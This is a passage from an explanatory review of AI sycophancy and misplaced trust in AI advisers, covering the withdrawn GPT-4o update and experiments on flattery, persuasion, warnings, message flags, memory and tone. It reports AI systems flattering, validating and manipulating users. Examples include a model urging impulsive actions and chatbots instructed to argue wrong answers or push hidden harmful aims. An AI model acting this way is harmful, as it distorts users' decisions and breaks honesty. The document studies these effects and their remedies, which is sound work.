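OpenAI came across a similar problem outside the laboratory. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

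The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

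A small number of users tried the new model before its release and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. After two days of wider use, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. People can therefore notice sycophancy, especially when it is severe and many of them compare their experiences, but their ratings of individual answers may not reveal it.

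In May 2025, OpenAI also named improvements to memory among the changes that may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Studies by Jain and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found increases in sycophancy in most or all of the models they tested. Neither study used ChatGPT's own memory feature, so the increase may be larger or smaller there.

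## Can people correct misplaced trust, and what helps them?

People can learn to rely less on an AI adviser that keeps getting things wrong, but apparently only if someone tells them it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence, getting about half right. They then discussed five with an adviser in text chats of up to five minutes, and answered those five again.

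In most of the experiments, the adviser was an OpenAI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four chats, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in. Some participants saw the correct answer after each chat, and others never did.

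### Learning with and without feedback

The clearest results come from an experiment with 420 students, because the researchers decided at random who got feedback. About half of the students chatted with the adviser, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The researchers chose a final question that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who chatted with it switched to that answer.

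| Adviser's record in the first four chats | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students got feedback, the adviser's record strongly affected whether they followed the advice. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often than the always-right one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .35). The pattern was similar in two earlier experiments, where students were unsure about the final questions. In those experiments, 95% of students who got feedback followed the always-right adviser and 61% followed the always-wrong one, compared with 90% and 89% without feedback.

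The 67% is less reassuring than it sounds, because these students had known the right answer and an adviser with a good record talked them out of it. From feedback, they learned which adviser was usually right, but not how to tell when it was wrong. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor specificity. They had reason to trust the adviser, since it had just corrected two answers they had felt sure of. But when an assistant is rarely wrong, its mistakes may be the hardest to catch.

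Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their table of results doesn't quite fit this, because learning that the adviser had been right seems to have raised the share of people who followed its advice from 38% to 67%.

Students who got no feedback in the earlier experiments still estimated that the always-right adviser made fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

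Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat less easily persuaded, but those who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were not. The students took part for course credit and had no money at stake, so people making real decisions may be more careful.

### Human advisers and flattery

In the last experiment, 263 American adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all got feedback. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of chats and with the human in 65%. On the final question, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record made little difference.

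The AI probably did better than the human advisers because it gave better explanations, so the result doesn't show that people prefer advice from a machine. These advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. The AI's messages were four times as long and much more likely to include calculations. About half the participants with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and their guess made no detectable difference to whether they followed the advice. The AI might not have done better than a physics teacher or, in Maria's case, a debt counsellor.

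Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When the AI disagreed with someone, the odds that it won them over were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them at some point, and 2.5 times as high if it did so in its first message. The second figure adjusts for how the participant opened the chat, which makes it less likely that the AI was merely praising people who had already begun to agree.

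The link between flattery and successful persuasion is still only a correlation, because nobody assigned the flattery at random. Phrases like "I get why you'd think that" were associated with failure, presumably because the AI used them on people who were resisting. Similarly, the AI may have flattered people who were already coming around, which would make flattery look more effective than it was. An AI also doesn't need flattery to persuade. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive. Personal engagement, such as asking about the participant's life, was also associated with success, but the link disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tactics they had tested.

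### Why personal advice rarely brings feedback

Maria won't see the correct answer after each chat. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why people seldom get useful feedback on advice. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they can't spot errors in the answers. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear. Other causes affect those results, so a rejected job application doesn't prove that the advice on the cover letter was bad. Some questions, such as whether Maria was right to apologise to her sister, never get a definite answer.

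Even prompt feedback can mislead when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose good advice works out 60% of the time and bad advice 40% (these figures are invented). If Maria follows five pieces of bad advice, there is about a 32% chance that most of them will work out, which would give her good reason to be pleased with the assistant even though all its advice was bad.

### How users question answers in real conversations

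Users who get no feedback can still ask the assistant to justify its answers. In the records that Biswas and Lin analysed, users questioned 28.7% of checkable answers, and a minority of conversations accounted for much of this questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned about 70% or more of those answers. This fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that checking depended more on the person than on the question.

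Very sceptical conversations were also more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than writing help (5%). This may be because people can often tell that technical advice is wrong when they try it, for example when a program doesn't run.

Users often had few sources to check. About 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The software that detected such appeals was wrong about a third of the time, and the records may have lost some sources. Even so, Biswas and Lin estimate that appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by between 10 and 20 to one. Replying "Are you sure?" doesn't give the user an independent check, because the same system that made the claim answers.

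Biswas and Lin didn't record whether the chatbots used names, memories or praise, so their study can't show whether a personal touch discourages people from asking questions.

### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested most remedies on overreliance in general, using assistants that weren't especially personal. The table separates those tests from tests involving memory, warmth or flattery. A dash marks missing evidence.

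| Remedy | Tests with memory, warmth or flattery | Tests on overreliance in general |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that expresses uncertainty | – | Less overreliance, but no reliable gain in judgment |
| Prompts to think before accepting | – | Less overreliance, at the cost of effort |
| A general warning | Less trust, no clear change in judgment | Mixed |
| Flags on particular messages | Much less influence | – |
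| Showing which memory shaped an answer | – | – |
| Switching memory off | No detectable change in bad suggestions accepted | – |
| A plainer tone | Fewer wrong answers accepted, and probably fewer right ones | – |

#### Wording that expresses uncertainty

People rely less on an answer that begins with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", according to research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026). In their paper on measuring overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to express uncertainty accurately, because users tend to hear a plain statement as a confident one.

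But language models often don't signal their uncertainty accurately. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that when nobody had asked them to hedge, models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. If Maria double-checked only the hedged answers, she would miss three quarters of the mistakes, and more than a third of the answers she checked would be right. Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, so the overall error rate was probably higher than in ordinary use.

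*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures, with advice from an AI. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI at the right times. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

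None of this research shows how people respond when an assistant is both friendly and openly uncertain. Hearing "I'm not completely sure, Maria, but I'd pay off the card" might make Maria more careful, but it might also make the assistant seem honest and therefore more trustworthy.

#### Prompts to think before accepting

An assistant can also prompt people to think for themselves, for example by asking for their own answer before showing its advice. *Is That Clear?* cites studies in which such prompts reduced overreliance, although people liked them less. It also cites evidence that questions designed to make users reason about an answer help them spot flawed claims. This is more promising than a hedge because it could help people tell good advice from bad instead of making them warier of all advice.

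For Maria, the question might be "What interest does your card charge, and what would the savings account pay?" She could answer from her bank statements, and the right decision would then be fairly obvious whatever the assistant's tone. But a prompt can't supply missing knowledge. Few people could work out by reasoning alone, for example, which country has the most forest per person.

Explanations are a less reliable way to get people thinking, since they tend to increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which sources that people could check worked better, reducing reliance on wrong answers and supporting it on right ones. However, *Is That Clear?* mentions that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

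Developers may hesitate to add features that users find annoying. If they judge an assistant by its ratings, a prompt that improves decisions could look like a failure.

#### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to be empathic and to treat the participant's actions as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human, and a third saw one warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning as the third, with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

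The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't detectably change how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence.

The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect was significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the confidence intervals for feeling in the right extend to about 0.20. A small benefit is therefore possible, though a large one is unlikely.

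A theoretical study, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulates users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally, and helps explain why knowing about sycophancy may not be enough. Users who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy were much less likely to spiral into a false belief, but some still did. The suspicious users soon detected a chatbot that agreed with nearly everything, but found it harder to discount a moderately sycophantic one correctly. Real people are presumably worse at this than the simulated users.

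Jones and colleagues also warned their participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. When participants got no feedback, nearly 90% still followed the adviser on questions they were unsure about. Since everyone in those experiments got the warning, we can't tell how many more would have followed the adviser without it.

#### Flags on particular messages

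A warning may work better if it points to the sentence it is about. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw a small tag on each message that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or false urgency. They could click the tag to see the phrase highlighted, an explanation of how it might be affecting them, and the chatbot's hidden motive.

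Participants who saw no tags moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw tags. The confidence interval for this 12-point difference runs from about 8 to 16 points.

But the tags revealed much more than flattery, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from pointing out the praise and how much from exposing the motive. Also, every chatbot in the experiment was trying to mislead people, so distrusting all of its advice was the right response. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same tags would make people reject good advice from a friendly assistant.

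The tags also depended on information that a real user wouldn't have. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each message, and the software displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The human judges agreed only moderately with each other. A product that used this method to flag flattery in ordinary conversations would therefore make many mistakes.

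#### Showing or switching off memory

Some users would like to see where a personal detail came from. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five interviewees discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from. One of the five learned only during the interview that assistants remember anything. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on AI companions, one user wanted the chatbot to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to mark memories as outdated or wrong. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating what users stated from what the system inferred about them.

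These are wishes and design ideas. None of the three studies tests whether such controls improve people's judgment, but there are reasons to expect some benefit. If ChatGPT's Sources panel showed Maria that an answer drew on her remark about the puppy and nothing about her debts, she could see that the answer was less personal than it looked. If the panel showed an outdated June deadline, she could correct the date.

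Showing memories might also backfire by making ordinary advice seem tailored to the user. A panel that lists six things the assistant "considered" resembles the personalized booklets that made smokers in Webb's study more ready to quit. In the AI-doctor study, giving patients a choice over their data made them more satisfied with a doctor that recalled social details. Controls may therefore make people more comfortable with an assistant without making them better at judging its advice.

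The evidence on switching memory off is more direct, because several experiments compared assistants with and without memory. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people whose chatbot had memory didn't accept detectably more of the impossible uses for a paperclip, so switching memory off probably wouldn't protect people much from misplaced trust. It may do more to improve the advice, since several models agreed with users less without a user profile.

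The drawback is that the assistant no longer knows about the June deadline. Maria could ask an important question twice, once in a normal chat and once in a chat without memory. If the recommendation changed, she could ask which stored fact changed it and whether that fact was a good reason. If the recommendation stayed the same, she would know only that her profile hadn't altered it. It could still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake both times.

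#### A plainer tone

*The Decision to Verify* is the most direct test of a plainer tone. People agreed with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers less often than with the warm chatbot's, and they probably agreed less often with the neutral chatbot's right answers too.

Some users already try to make their assistants less agreeable or less personal. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 169 people who had customized an AI, most often ChatGPT. Forty per cent wanted emotional support or companionship, but 19% wanted more pushback, and a few made the assistant more like a tool. One of them preferred it to be colder "so I feel a bit more in control". Another participant had tried to stop the assistant from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant".

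That feeling of control could inflate trust. Several participants were more confident in the answers because they had chosen the assistant's tone, values, sources or boundaries. One had told it to "double check and triple check" its answers, which doesn't guarantee that it will or that the checks work. Skjuve and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had customized an AI were more forgiving when it failed. Someone who sets an assistant to be blunt may therefore trust it more, because blunt answers sound honest.

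### Would a plainer tone make people reject good advice?

Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on the risks of humanlike design. They want designers to match humanlike cues to what a system can do, rather than simply remove them. A capable assistant could then be warmer than a poor one.

A rough calculation supports their objection. With the invented starting rates used earlier for *The Decision to Verify*, a plainer tone would make people accept 12 fewer of every hundred right answers and 18 fewer of every hundred wrong ones. If the assistant were right 80% of the time, then over a hundred questions people would reject about ten more right answers and avoid about four more wrong ones. The plainer tone would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did nearly three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the assistant were right less than 60% of the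 time, the plainer tone would be better even if both mistakes were equally harmful.

These figures depend on imprecise estimates, and the effect on right answers may be due to chance. Still, they are some evidence that a plainer tone makes more sense for risky decisions than for everyday ones. Maria loses very little if she misses a good film tip or follows a bad one, but she could lose her savings on a bad investment.

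People also differ in how much they trust chatbots to begin with. When Yazan and colleagues asked their 199 participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 31 wrote that they distrust chatbots by default and 19 that they trust them by default. A colder assistant might help people who trust chatbots by default, but make those who distrust them even less willing to accept a right answer.

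Xiao and colleagues' proposal also has a weakness, because an assistant's competence varies from question to question. A tone that suits its average performance will be too reassuring when it makes a mistake. Matching the tone to each answer would require the model to identify doubtful answers, which its hedging shows it does poorly.

A moderate tone may avoid some of the trade-off. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the gain in trust came from raising warmth from minimal to medium. A developer could therefore probably drop "Amazing question!" and the emojis without making people reject much good advice. An assistant can take half a sentence to acknowledge that Maria is worried about money and then tell her plainly to pay off the card.

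### What the rules ask

Developers' rules address flattery and manipulation more than the use of names or memories. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of its rules for model behaviour, that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". In October 2026 it reorganized the Model Spec around five values, which include honesty and human agency. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy and encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. By that standard, Maria may rely on Claude for the arithmetic, but she probably wouldn't endorse following its advice because it remembered her puppy.

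The European Union's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban might cover a chatbot that secretly steers people towards risky investments, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a cheerful greeting.

Laws on humanlike chatbots mostly concern companion chatbots and children. California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B targets companion features considered unsafe for minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite both as background to their experiment, in which the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on trust or judgment. Users of an AI assistant usually already know that it is AI. In Jones and colleagues' last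 experiment, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, and 69% of those still adopted its answer to the final question.
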